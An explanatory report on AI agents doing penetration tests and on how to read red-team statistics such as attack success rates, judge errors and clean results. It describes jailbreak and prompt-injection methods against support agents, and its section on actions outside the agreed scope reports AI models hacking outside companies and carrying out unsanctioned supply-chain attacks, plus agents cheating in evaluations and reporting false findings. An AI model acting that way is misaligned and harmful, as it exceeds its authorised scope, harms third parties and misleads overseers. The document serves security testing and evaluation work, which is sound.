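Human testers played the part of the refund ring, and the retailer paid for every hour of their work. AI agents can now do much of that work. In older comparisons of scanners with human testers, the automated work was mostly fast and shallow. That doesn't hold for AI-run penetration tests, so a buyer can no longer judge a test's depth by asking whether software ran it.

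### How the agents work

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) describes an open-source system called ARTEMIS. One language model, the supervisor, keeps a task list and notes, and assigns jobs to sub-agents, each with instructions written for its job. A sub-agent runs a command, reads the output and then chooses the next command. When a scan finds something promising, the supervisor starts another sub-agent to investigate it while the rest continue. A separate component, the triager, checks that each reported flaw is relevant and tries to reproduce it. Because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, ARTEMIS regularly summarises its progress, clears the model's input and resumes from the summary, which lets it work for 16 hours or more.

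Suppose the retailer has made the repairs prompted by the refund-ring test and now buys an AI-run test of a copy of its support agent, filled with invented orders. One testing agent sends ordinary requests and finds that the support agent accepts a refund request from an unfamiliar email address if the message contains the right order number and postcode. This is convenient for customers who have changed their email address, and it looks harmless because refunds now go only to the card used for the purchase. Another testing agent finds that the support agent checks for earlier refunds by searching for the sender's email address.

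Together, the two findings suggest that a customer who writes from three addresses will get three refunds. The testing agents try this on a $150 order, and the payment records show $450 in refunds. Before the finding goes into the report, a verifying agent repeats the attack on a fresh order and checks the payment records again.

A scan could include a request from an unfamiliar address, but the reply wouldn't affect what the scanner sent next. The scanner would test each feature separately, and each would pass.

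### Agents against professionals

Lin and colleagues' study is still the best controlled comparison of AI agents with human testers. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to attack a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, and gave several AI systems the same task. People and agents worked from the same kind of virtual machine. The people had up to ten hours of active work, so the researchers counted only what ARTEMIS, one of the AI systems, found in its first ten hours.

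Each flaw earned points for its severity and for the technical skill that finding and exploiting it required. These are some of the results:

| Tester | Findings submitted | Share that were valid | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring person | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest person | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
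| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring person | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS using several models beat nine of the ten professionals. GPT-5 alone beat half of them when run in ARTEMIS, two when run in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and none when run in a research system called CyAgent. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes, and both it and CyAgent mostly reported the kind of flaw a scanner finds. Knowing which model a service uses therefore doesn't tell a buyer much about how thorough the service is.

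People and agents missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over Windows machines through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS struggled to operate the page, reported some minor faults in it and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals exploited. Modern browsers refused to load the server's page because its encryption was outdated, and the professionals gave up, while ARTEMIS used a command-line tool that could ignore the problem. One of the strongest professionals also noted a vulnerable server but never went back to it, which a system with spare sub-agents can avoid.

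The cost figures make the agents look somewhat cheaper than they were. ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour with GPT-5 and $59 with several models, and Lin and colleagues compare this with an American penetration tester's average salary, about $60 an hour. Clients pay a testing firm much more than the tester's salary, so a comparison with the firm's fees would favour the agents even more. But the $18 excludes the wages of the researcher who watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and of the person from the university's IT department who monitored the network.

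Ten people and two runs of ARTEMIS are too few for firm rankings, and the scoring deliberately rewarded difficult attacks over easy ones that might worry a client just as much. The IT staff also knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, so the experiment measured how well people and agents find flaws but not how well they avoid detection. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones are far more capable.

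### A hardened network for $168

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to be attacked. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network whose designers had planted a way in. AISI reported at the time that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

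AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Three OpenAI models attacked it without human help:

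| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, rather than only working through a checklist of known techniques. AISI had not seen this before in its ranges.

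Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the limits of the result. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or restrict help with hacking, so a customer using the public version shouldn't expect the same performance. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching it, no cloud systems and no real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login details, so in effect they began like an attacker who already had a foothold.

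Penetration testers often start from a foothold to save time, so the error matters less for judging the models as testers than as attackers. The absence of staff matters more, because without them the result is no evidence that the models could go unnoticed, which is what the retailer wanted to know about the refund ring. It is still strong evidence that these models can find and follow a long route through a defended network.

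AI models cannot break into everything. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones in a test that includes finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In a case from October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which drew on reporting by The Washington Post, the agents exploited flaws in third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales, and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages.

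Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached limited information in its IT, sales and human-resources systems, but said that its source code, its models and users' conversations with Claude were safe. It also said that its monitoring had spotted some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it blocked Cathedral's access the same day, and that Cathedral had exaggerated what the flaws meant for national security. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking its bug bounty rules, while Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research.

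Each company benefits from its own version of events. Cathedral gains customers if the incident sounds alarming, and Anthropic loses some. But they agree on the main point, that AI agents got into a live company's internal systems through its suppliers' software. The dispute over bounty rules is about whether this was an authorised penetration test or a break-in.

As with McKinsey's AI platform in February, the agents got in through ordinary software. This calls for some caution about the evidence, because the university network, Zero Energy and Anthropic's business systems are all quite different from an AI agent that answers emails. Agents that are good at attacking networks are probably good at attacking other agents too, but none of these three cases tested that.

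### What makes a test deep

The evidence shows that automated tests can be deep, so depth is better judged by what the tester did than by whether the test was automated. A deep test adapts to what the target does, combines small flaws into a serious one, verifies that the result is real, and pursues something an attacker would want. ARTEMIS did much of this and Codex did little, although both could use GPT-5.

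Human testers vary in the same way. In the university experiment, the weaker professionals relied too heavily on automated tools and didn't check the output, while the best two combined scanning with careful manual work. A tester who types 200 prompts from a spreadsheet and marks off the refusals is still doing a checklist scan, but more slowly than an automated tool would.

A realistic goal is the easiest of the four to neglect, because AI agents can adapt, chain and verify very well while pursuing a goal the client doesn't care about. If the retailer's testing agents spend 15 hours taking over a server that holds old product photographs, the report will be impressive but won't make the refunds any safer.

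### What testing firms say they do

In *AI in Penetration Testing*, a 2026 survey of testing firms by the accreditation body CREST, only 9% of organisations said they used autonomous agents to test, while 47% said they used AI to write reports and 44% to scan for weaknesses and list a target's machines and services. Simpson (2026), announcing the results on 31 March, added that firms still relied heavily on people for the riskier stages.

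The November survey covered 26 providers of threat-led penetration tests, mainly for financial firms. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* that 81% had gone beyond experimenting with AI. The most common use was again reporting and assessment, followed by reconnaissance and preparation. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question about authority let AI carry out tests autonomously, but one commercial provider did.

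The two surveys don't show a rise from 9% to 81%, because the 9% refers to agents that test on their own, while the 81% refers to any regular use of AI, including tidying up a report. The samples are also small. In the November survey, 81% is about 21 firms. If one in five regulated providers allowed autonomous testing, a random sample of 11 would still include none of them about 9% of the time.

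Both surveys also rely on firms' descriptions of their own work, and the CREST-accredited firms in the March survey have a reason to tell their accreditor that people remain firmly in charge. Even so, the general picture is believable. The firms that test banks use AI a lot, mostly for paperwork and preparation, but they keep people in control of the attack itself, partly because of the risks.

### Invented findings and borrowed success

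In the university experiment, the ten professionals submitted 71 findings, of which about two were invalid. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which about seven were invalid, even though the triager had checked them. In one case, the server answered "200 OK", the standard code for a successful request, so ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password. The server had actually sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

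False findings waste the client's time and can hide real ones. Agents can also succeed by cheating, which AISI found in all of its evaluations of models' hacking abilities. In a commercial test, an agent might find an administrator's password in a setup file that the provider left on the testing machine, log in with it and report a break-in.

Both problems require evidence that the agents can't write themselves. When the consultancy Booz Allen ranked models by their ability to take over a network, it scored what it could confirm from the network's own logs and ignored the models' claims, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. For the retailer, the payment records provide this evidence.

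### Actions outside the agreed scope

*OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (ABC News, July 2026) reported that an OpenAI system trained to look for vulnerabilities had hacked another company on its own. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords.

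AI agents also took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine AISI cyber evaluation. AISI later examined why the model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (an attack on a target through software or suppliers it depends on). In simulations published in September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models.

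Human testers sometimes leave the agreed scope too, but they usually understand contracts and fear prison. The retailer's rules of engagement forbid attacks on suppliers. If that rule appears only in the testing agents' instructions, nothing enforces it, just as nothing enforces a refund limit that appears only in the support agent's system prompt. The provider should also block the testing agents' network access to everything outside the scope. AISI kept Zero Energy disconnected from the internet throughout. Lin and colleagues ran agents against live systems and could stop a run by killing the program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. They saw no agent leave the agreed scope.

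### Client data in somebody else's model

Most testing agents use a model that runs on another company's computers, so an agent may send that company anything it reads. In CREST's November survey, 92% of respondents thought that sending client information to an outside AI service needed the client's explicit approval, but only 62% thought that autonomous testing did.

This concern also applies to uses of AI that seem safe, such as writing reports. The draft report is probably the most sensitive document in the job, since it lists unfixed flaws and explains how to exploit them. A client that forbids autonomous attacks but sets no rules for AI report writing may have overlooked the more serious risk.

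A provider can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its own machines. The model will be somewhat less skilled than the best closed ones. In mid-2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap would be acceptable for many tests.

### An attacker like any other

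Because a language model is trained on accounts of many attackers, it may blend their methods when asked to behave like a refund-fraud ring, including fake login pages and malicious attachments that this ring never uses. CREST's November report warned that biases in AI models could introduce such generic patterns and make different attackers harder to tell apart. Among the providers that used AI to emulate attackers, however, 86% said it had improved accuracy and realism. These providers were assessing their own work, and a fluent, detailed plan can seem realistic without matching how the ring behaves.

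A generic AI attacker is sometimes the right one to imitate, though. In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Criminals are using agent software designed for red teaming, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones, and none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. A test that emulates these criminals should use AI agents, because it would be less realistic without them.

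Even the retailer's ring, with its $500 budget, could pay for almost three median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. But paying wouldn't be enough to get the same performance, because the public version has safeguards.

### Waiting for permission

Many firms deal with the risks by having a person approve the agents' actions. Sage, an open-source assistant for tests that start from a foothold, plans tasks and waits for the tester's approval (Van Tuyl, 2026). The wait only slows down an ordinary penetration test, but it can change the result of a test of detection.

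Suppose the retailer's fraud desk has an alarm that goes off when the support agent receives more than five suspicious refund requests in an hour. A fraud ring using AI agents could send 11 requests in ten minutes, which would trigger the alarm. If a tester takes half an hour to approve each message, the support agent never receives more than two or three in an hour, and the alarm doesn't go off. The testers would then report that the fraud desk missed the attack, when it would have detected a real one at full speed. A slow test can also make the defenses look better than they are. An analyst who checks refunds every few hours might catch the slow attack halfway through, but a fast one would be over before the next check.

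CREST's report recommends documenting such changes and considering how they affect the conclusions. The provider could also reduce the delays it has to explain by approving routine steps in advance, with firm limits on what the agents can access and spend, and requiring individual approval only for steps that could do damage.

### The case for human judgement

The university experiment gives some support to a sceptic who accepts all of this evidence but still wants people to run the test. The person who came first had a much higher complexity score than ARTEMIS, and the best professionals were more likely to use one flaw to get further in, whereas ARTEMIS tended to submit its finding and move on. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found all four, so it had the technical skill but had failed to identify what was worth pursuing.

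Hiring people because agents can't do a particular task may not make sense for long, however. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but by November a newer model from the same company succeeded every time. Anyone who hires people for this reason should check again in a few months whether agents can do the task.

Responsibility is a better reason to keep people involved. AI now makes it easy to clone a manager's voice to deceive a junior employee on the fraud desk, but this could humiliate the employee, so someone has to decide whether to do it. Someone also has to notice if the agents find a real customer's medical letter in an attachment, and stop them. The client needs a person who can explain why the test left something out and who will answer for the report if it is wrong. An agent may well give good advice on all these matters, but it can't be held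 responsible for them by being fired or sued.

People don't have to type the attacks themselves. The retailer could reasonably have agents search a copy of its system for flaws after every major change, at a few hundred dollars a time, and pay experienced testers to choose which attacker to emulate, set the limits, check the findings and run the occasional live exercise. A firm that charges for two weeks of expert work but delivers one night of agents' output without reading it is doing what firms did in 2010 when they sold scanner output as expert testing, even if the agents' output is much better.

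## Interpreting attack success rates and clean results

Providers usually sum up a test in one figure, whether people or AI agents run it. This may be an attack success rate, such as 4%, or a clean result, such as no successes in 520 attempts. Besides the target itself, both figures depend on the attacks, the number of tries, the judge and the target's set-up. Changing any one of these four can change the figure more than a real improvement in security would.

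An attack success rate can depend on test settings that are easy to overlook, such as whether the model reasons at length before acting. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for prompt injections against models that operate a web browser. Without added safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time when the model reasoned at length and 17.8% of the time when it didn't. For the newer Claude Opus 5, the difference was small and in the opposite direction, with rates of 3.7% with lengthy reasoning and 4.3% without it.

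VentureBeat highlighted a starker contrast in the figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, attackers failed in all 200 attempts. When the model worked through a graphical interface, their success rate was 17.8% on a single try and 78.6% by the 200th. A buyer who saw only the coding result might have thought the model was immune.

### Comparing two rates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They treat a reported rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack, under certain conditions, gets a result that really is harmful. They consider a comparison meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate accurately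 measures its own probability (measurement validity).

They explain conceptual coherence with an example from medicine. Nobody would call a new treatment better because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old treatment's three-year rate. A bigger trial wouldn't help, because it would only measure those mismatched rates more precisely.

Something similar happened when Huang and colleagues (2023) compared two jailbreak methods on Meta's Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method varied the settings that control a model's randomness. It collected eight replies at each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 replies to every harmful request, and software picked the most promising one for the judge. The second method searched for a string of characters that would weaken the model's refusals, and the judge saw a single reply. If a model complies with a request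 only 1% of the time, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. The two figures therefore can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the second method 392 tries as well.

They also tested how often repeated requests succeed without a jailbreak. They took 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues (2024), sent each one unchanged to a version of Llama 2, and collected 50 replies at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had scored 88%, with about 50 tries and a slightly different judge. Much of that jailbreak's high score may have come from the number of tries.

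Some of the 160 requests were poor tests of safety. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten political requests had an answer that would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules. A high success rate on such requests might mean only that the model was being helpful, so the rate is not a valid measure of safety even if everyone uses the same number of tries.

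If one provider finds a 3% success rate for the retailer's support agent and another finds 30% for a competitor's, the retailer can't conclude that its own agent is safer. It would need to know that both providers tried to cause the same kind of harm, with similar access and the same number of tries, and that their judges were about equally accurate.

### Repeated tries

Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that all *k* tries fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is:

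1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An attack with a 2% chance of success per try has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries and an 87% chance in 100. A provider could truthfully report any of these figures for the same system.

The formula also assumes that every attack in the set has the same chance of working. Real attacks vary, and this makes a large difference. All three sets of attacks below succeed 2% of the time on average:

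| Set of attacks | At least one success in 1 try | In 10 tries | In 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attack works 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| One attack in five works 10% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 13% | 20% |
| One attack in 50 always works, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Published figures tend to fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for one older model of 4.7% with one try, 33.6% with 10 and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for 10 tries and 99% for 100. Evidently most of the easy successes came in the early tries, and the remaining attacks had little chance of working no matter how often they were repeated.

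Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a way to predict this slowdown. They assume each harmful request has its own chance of success on each try, and they model the spread of those chances with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. After a large number of tries, *N*, the share of requests that have never succeeded is roughly a constant times *N*^(−α). If α is 0.4, for example, about 40% of the requests that have never succeeded after *N* tries will still not have succeeded after ten times as many.

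In one set of experiments, the more successful of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini after one try was the less successful by 15 tries. In the same experiments, a forecasting method used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. A provider can therefore save money by extrapolating from a smaller test, but only for the same attacks, target and judge. The method also assumes that the attacker learns nothing between tries.

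*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reversed the ranking of two attack methods by changing the rules of the test. At first, automatically rewriting requests succeeded 64% of the time against Vicuna, a small model, while wrapping them in a science-fiction story succeeded 32% of the time. But the rewriting method could collect up to 25 replies per request and the story method only one. With a limit of five replies each, the story method rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The researchers also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies doesn't explain the whole reversal. They used only 50 requests and didn't repeat the experiment, so the exact figures matter less than the change in ranking.

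A provider can also choose what to count. In September 2026, Anthropic published results from an adaptive attacking tool that had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. Without the company's extra defences against prompt injection, 9.26% of the tool's attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Claude Opus 5, a more than threefold difference. The gap was much smaller when counting scenarios in which the tool succeeded at least once, which were 31 of the 40 for Fable 5.1 and 27 for Opus 5.

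The count of scenarios matters more if an attacker can keep trying and a single success would be a disaster, while the count of attempts matters more if attackers get only one or two chances. Which count matters more for the support agent depends partly on the fraud desk. If staff freeze an account after five suspicious emails, an attack with a 2% chance per try has about a 10% chance of working before the freeze, provided the thief can't open another account.

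*The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a stricter count, in which an attack succeeds only if every try works. Over five tries, an attack that works half the time would score 97% if one success is enough and 3% if all five must succeed. The strict count is a poor measure of whether a thief could steal once, but it is more useful for judging a fraud ring that needs 25 refunds and can't risk many failures.

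### Judge errors

Suppose 1% of attacks on the support agent truly succeed, and the judge catches 80% of the successes but wrongly flags 5% of the failures. In 10,000 attempts there will be 100 successes, of which the judge flags 80, and 9,900 failures, of which it flags 495. The provider will report 575 successes, or 5.75%, almost six times the true rate. In general:

reported rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

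With this judge, the reported rate would be 5% even if no attack had ever worked.

A provider that knows its judge's error rates can estimate the true attack success rate from the reported one. It subtracts the share of failed attacks wrongly flagged from the reported rate, then divides by the difference between the share of successful attacks correctly flagged and the share of failed attacks wrongly flagged: (5.75 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5) = 1%. Small mistakes in the error rates can make this estimate useless. If the judge actually flags 4% of failed attacks, the same calculation gives a true rate of 2.3%, and if it flags 6%, the result is below zero. Reading all 575 flagged replies is safer and probably takes no more than a day or two.

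Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks on each system succeed and the judge classifies about 80% of replies from each correctly, yet the measured success rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other. These rates would result if the judge caught 76% of successes and wrongly flagged 16% of failures as successes on the first system, but caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30% on the second. This could happen if, for instance, one model tends to refuse in a style that the judge misclassifies.

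Nguyen and colleagues found a far larger gap when they changed the judge. One of their attacks translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack scored 96.0%, the best of eight attacks, when the judge counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It scored 2.7%, the worst, when the judge was a language model that also assessed whether the reply was specific and convincing. In 31 of the 50 replies the researchers examined, the target had only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

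Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of ten failures 40% of the time and at least one of 100 failures 99% of the time. A provider that makes 100 attempts per request and counts a single flag as a success could therefore report a success rate near 100% even if every attempt failed.

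*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that this is a practical problem. The researchers collected 6,642 human verdicts on replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. Only 1,437 of the verdicts, or 22%, agreed with the judge (the paper appears to have swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless replies). In one comparison, an attack that repeatedly retried a request with random character changes had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

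The researchers also ran four other judges on a selection of these replies, half harmful and half harmless, and the judges did little better than chance. The selection left out everything the first judge had passed, including the blunt refusals that are easiest to assess, so the result doesn't mean that judges get half of all replies wrong. But the replies that were kept are the ones that determine a reported success rate. Having several judges vote didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. Collecting several flagged replies to each request, instead of stopping at the first, gave more reliable results.

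### The rule of three

If an attack has probability *p* of succeeding on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of no successes at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives a 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

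*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to a test with 520 prompts, the number in the retailer's scan. The upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. That is useful to know, but much weaker than "no attack works". If the true rate were 0.1%, 520 independent trials would produce a clean result 59% of the time. To reduce that chance to 5%, the provider would need nearly 3,000 trials.

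Whether an attack success rate of 0.1% matters depends on the number of attacks and the harm each success does. If thieves send a retailer's support agent 10,000 attack emails a year and each success costs $200, the retailer will lose about $2,000 a year, which is less than a good test would cost. But if one success could expose every customer's address, 0.1% is far too high.

The bound also depends on the judge, because it covers only the successes the judge can detect. A judge that catches only 80% of successes raises a bound of 0.57% to about 0.72%, and one that misses nearly half, like the weakest PyRIT judge Microsoft measured, raises it to about 1%.

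### Related prompts

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but many test sets contain variations on a few ideas. If the support agent ignores a fake returns policy written in formal English, it will probably ignore the same policy with two words changed, so the second test adds little information.

Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ, between results in the same group. It is 0 if one result gives no information about the others and 1 if they always agree. When each group contains *m* tests, the effective sample size is roughly the total number of tests divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

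Consider again the 13,000 tests that a provider made from 520 prompts, or 25 tests per prompt. These are the bounds for a clean result:

| Correlation within each group | Effective number of tests | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 3,824 | 0.08% |
| 1 | 520 | 0.6% |

Even a modest correlation more than triples the bound. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the rule of three is only an approximation, and recommends a model that handles the correlation directly. In practice, estimating the correlation may be harder than choosing the model. Every result in a clean run is the same, so the provider has to estimate the correlation from an earlier test in which some attacks worked.

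### Stock prompts and real attackers

The bound covers only attacks like those in the test. The support agent might refuse every request for malware but obey every email that contains a false returns rule. A provider could send it a million requests for malware, get a clean result, and calculate a tiny upper bound, yet the refund ring would still succeed on its first try. Sending more malware requests wouldn't help, because the test would still include no emails like the ring's.

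Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages that people had sent to chatbots. On one measure of shared wording, prompts within the test sets scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real messages. This shows only that the test sets don't resemble ordinary use, and their designers never meant them to. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

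Tests that include attackers who adapt provide better evidence. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, found that fixed tricks such as ciphers and role-play succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts against each model. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from an attacker model that rewrote its prompts after each refusal, usually within one or two rewrites. A clean result from the fixed tricks alone would have been roughly accurate for those tricks, but it would have badly understated the risk from an adaptive attacker.

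In tests by the security firm Gray Swan, the adaptive tool broke Claude Fable 5.1 in 31 of 40 coding scenarios, while a fixed set of stored attacks succeeded in coding tasks only 0.3% of the time, even with 15 tries. Adaptation doesn't explain the whole gap, because the tool had 200 tries per scenario and had trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. Anthropic describes these conditions as deliberately generous to the attacker, but still warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

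Public contests have the same limitation, although their participants can adapt. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discussed a challenge in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate. Willison thought the models had become much harder to attack, but he still wouldn't use one where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. The bound applies only to attackers like the participants, who may not have included skilled criminals.

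### Telling safe systems from unsafe ones

A test can succeed often and still be a poor test. If a provider counts any rude reply as a success, its testers will probably get one from almost every support agent, including adequate ones. If they happen to fail against the retailer's agent, that is only slight evidence that the agent is better than the others.

This test lacks what Kaur calls "discrimination". Calculating it requires knowing how often the test succeeds against an unsafe system and how often it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. The significance of a clean result depends on how much more likely the test is to *fail* against the safe system than against the unsafe one.

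In Kaur's first example, a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. It therefore fails against 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely if the system is safe. If the retailer initially thought its agent had a 50% chance of being unsafe, one failed campaign should lower that to 10%. A second, independent failure should lower it to about 1%.

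In the second example, the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, so it fails against 10% and 15%. A failure is therefore only 1.5 times as likely with a safe system as with an unsafe one. One failure lowers the retailer's estimate of the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to 40%. Five independent failures, which would take five times as much work, lower it only to about 12%. They are slightly weaker evidence of safety than one failure of the first campaign, although both campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe systems.

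The same calculation works for a scan, if "unsafe" and "safe" each mean a particular success rate:

| Test with a clean result | Chance of that result if unsafe | Chance if safe | Chance that the system is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 prompts; 0.1% succeed if unsafe, 0.05% if safe | 59% | 77% | 44% |
| 520 prompts; 1% succeed if unsafe, 0.5% if safe | 0.5% | 7% | 7% |
| One campaign; 90% and 10% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
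| One campaign; 90% and 85% | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| Five campaigns; 90% and 85% | 0.001% | 0.008% | 12% |

The second row supports Kaur's defence of fixed tests. Several hundred independent prompts can provide strong evidence at a low price when an unsafe system would fail fairly often, but they provide hardly any when failures are rare.

One adaptive campaign counts as one trial, however many messages the testers send. If an expert sends 100 emails, revising each in response to the last, the attempts aren't independent, and all 100 may fail because the expert started with a bad idea. A second trial requires starting again with different testers, or at least with an AI agent that has no information from the earlier attempt. Kaur thinks people are most likely to misuse this method in the tester's favour by counting each message as a separate trial.

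To measure how often a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, the provider needs a positive control, which is a target with known flaws. If its testers can't break a support agent that is known to be vulnerable, their failure to break the retailer's agent is no evidence that it is secure. A clean result can come from a secure system or an incompetent test, and without a control nobody can tell which. A buyer can create such a control by planting flaws.

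Testing a provider on a few control systems gives only a rough estimate of its success rate. If it breaks nine out of ten vulnerable systems, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. At 56%, with a 10% success rate against safe systems, one failed campaign would lower the retailer's estimate of the chance that its system is vulnerable from 50% to only about 33%. The controls also have to resemble the real target, because testers may find an obvious planted flaw but miss a subtle natural one, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

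Estimating the success rate against safe systems is harder, because someone must first decide which systems are safe enough. A provider could try its campaign on several well-protected agents and use a cautiously high estimate, which would make a clean result weaker evidence of safety.

Kaur's method depends on independent trials and a fixed rule for what counts as harm. It also compares only two possibilities, though a real system could fall between or outside them. The 90%, 85% and 10% figures are invented to show the arithmetic, and no published test has been shown to reach them. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security vendor that may gain if buyers prefer skilled attacks to stock prompts. But the paper also argues that critics have been too dismissive of stock prompts, and anyone can check its formulas with a calculator.

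### One success and one failure

A single successful emulation proves that an attack is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude this use of red teaming from their criticism because an example of harm is informative without a success rate. The refund-ring exercise proved that someone with a customer account, an email address and some leaked order numbers could get money from that version of the support agent. That would remain true even if every attack by other testers failed.

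The exercise doesn't establish how likely a real ring is to succeed. The testers collected 12 refunds, but all came from the same false rule in a single campaign, so they count as one success in one trial. A typical ring might never think of that rule, and a more skilled one might have taken $5,000.

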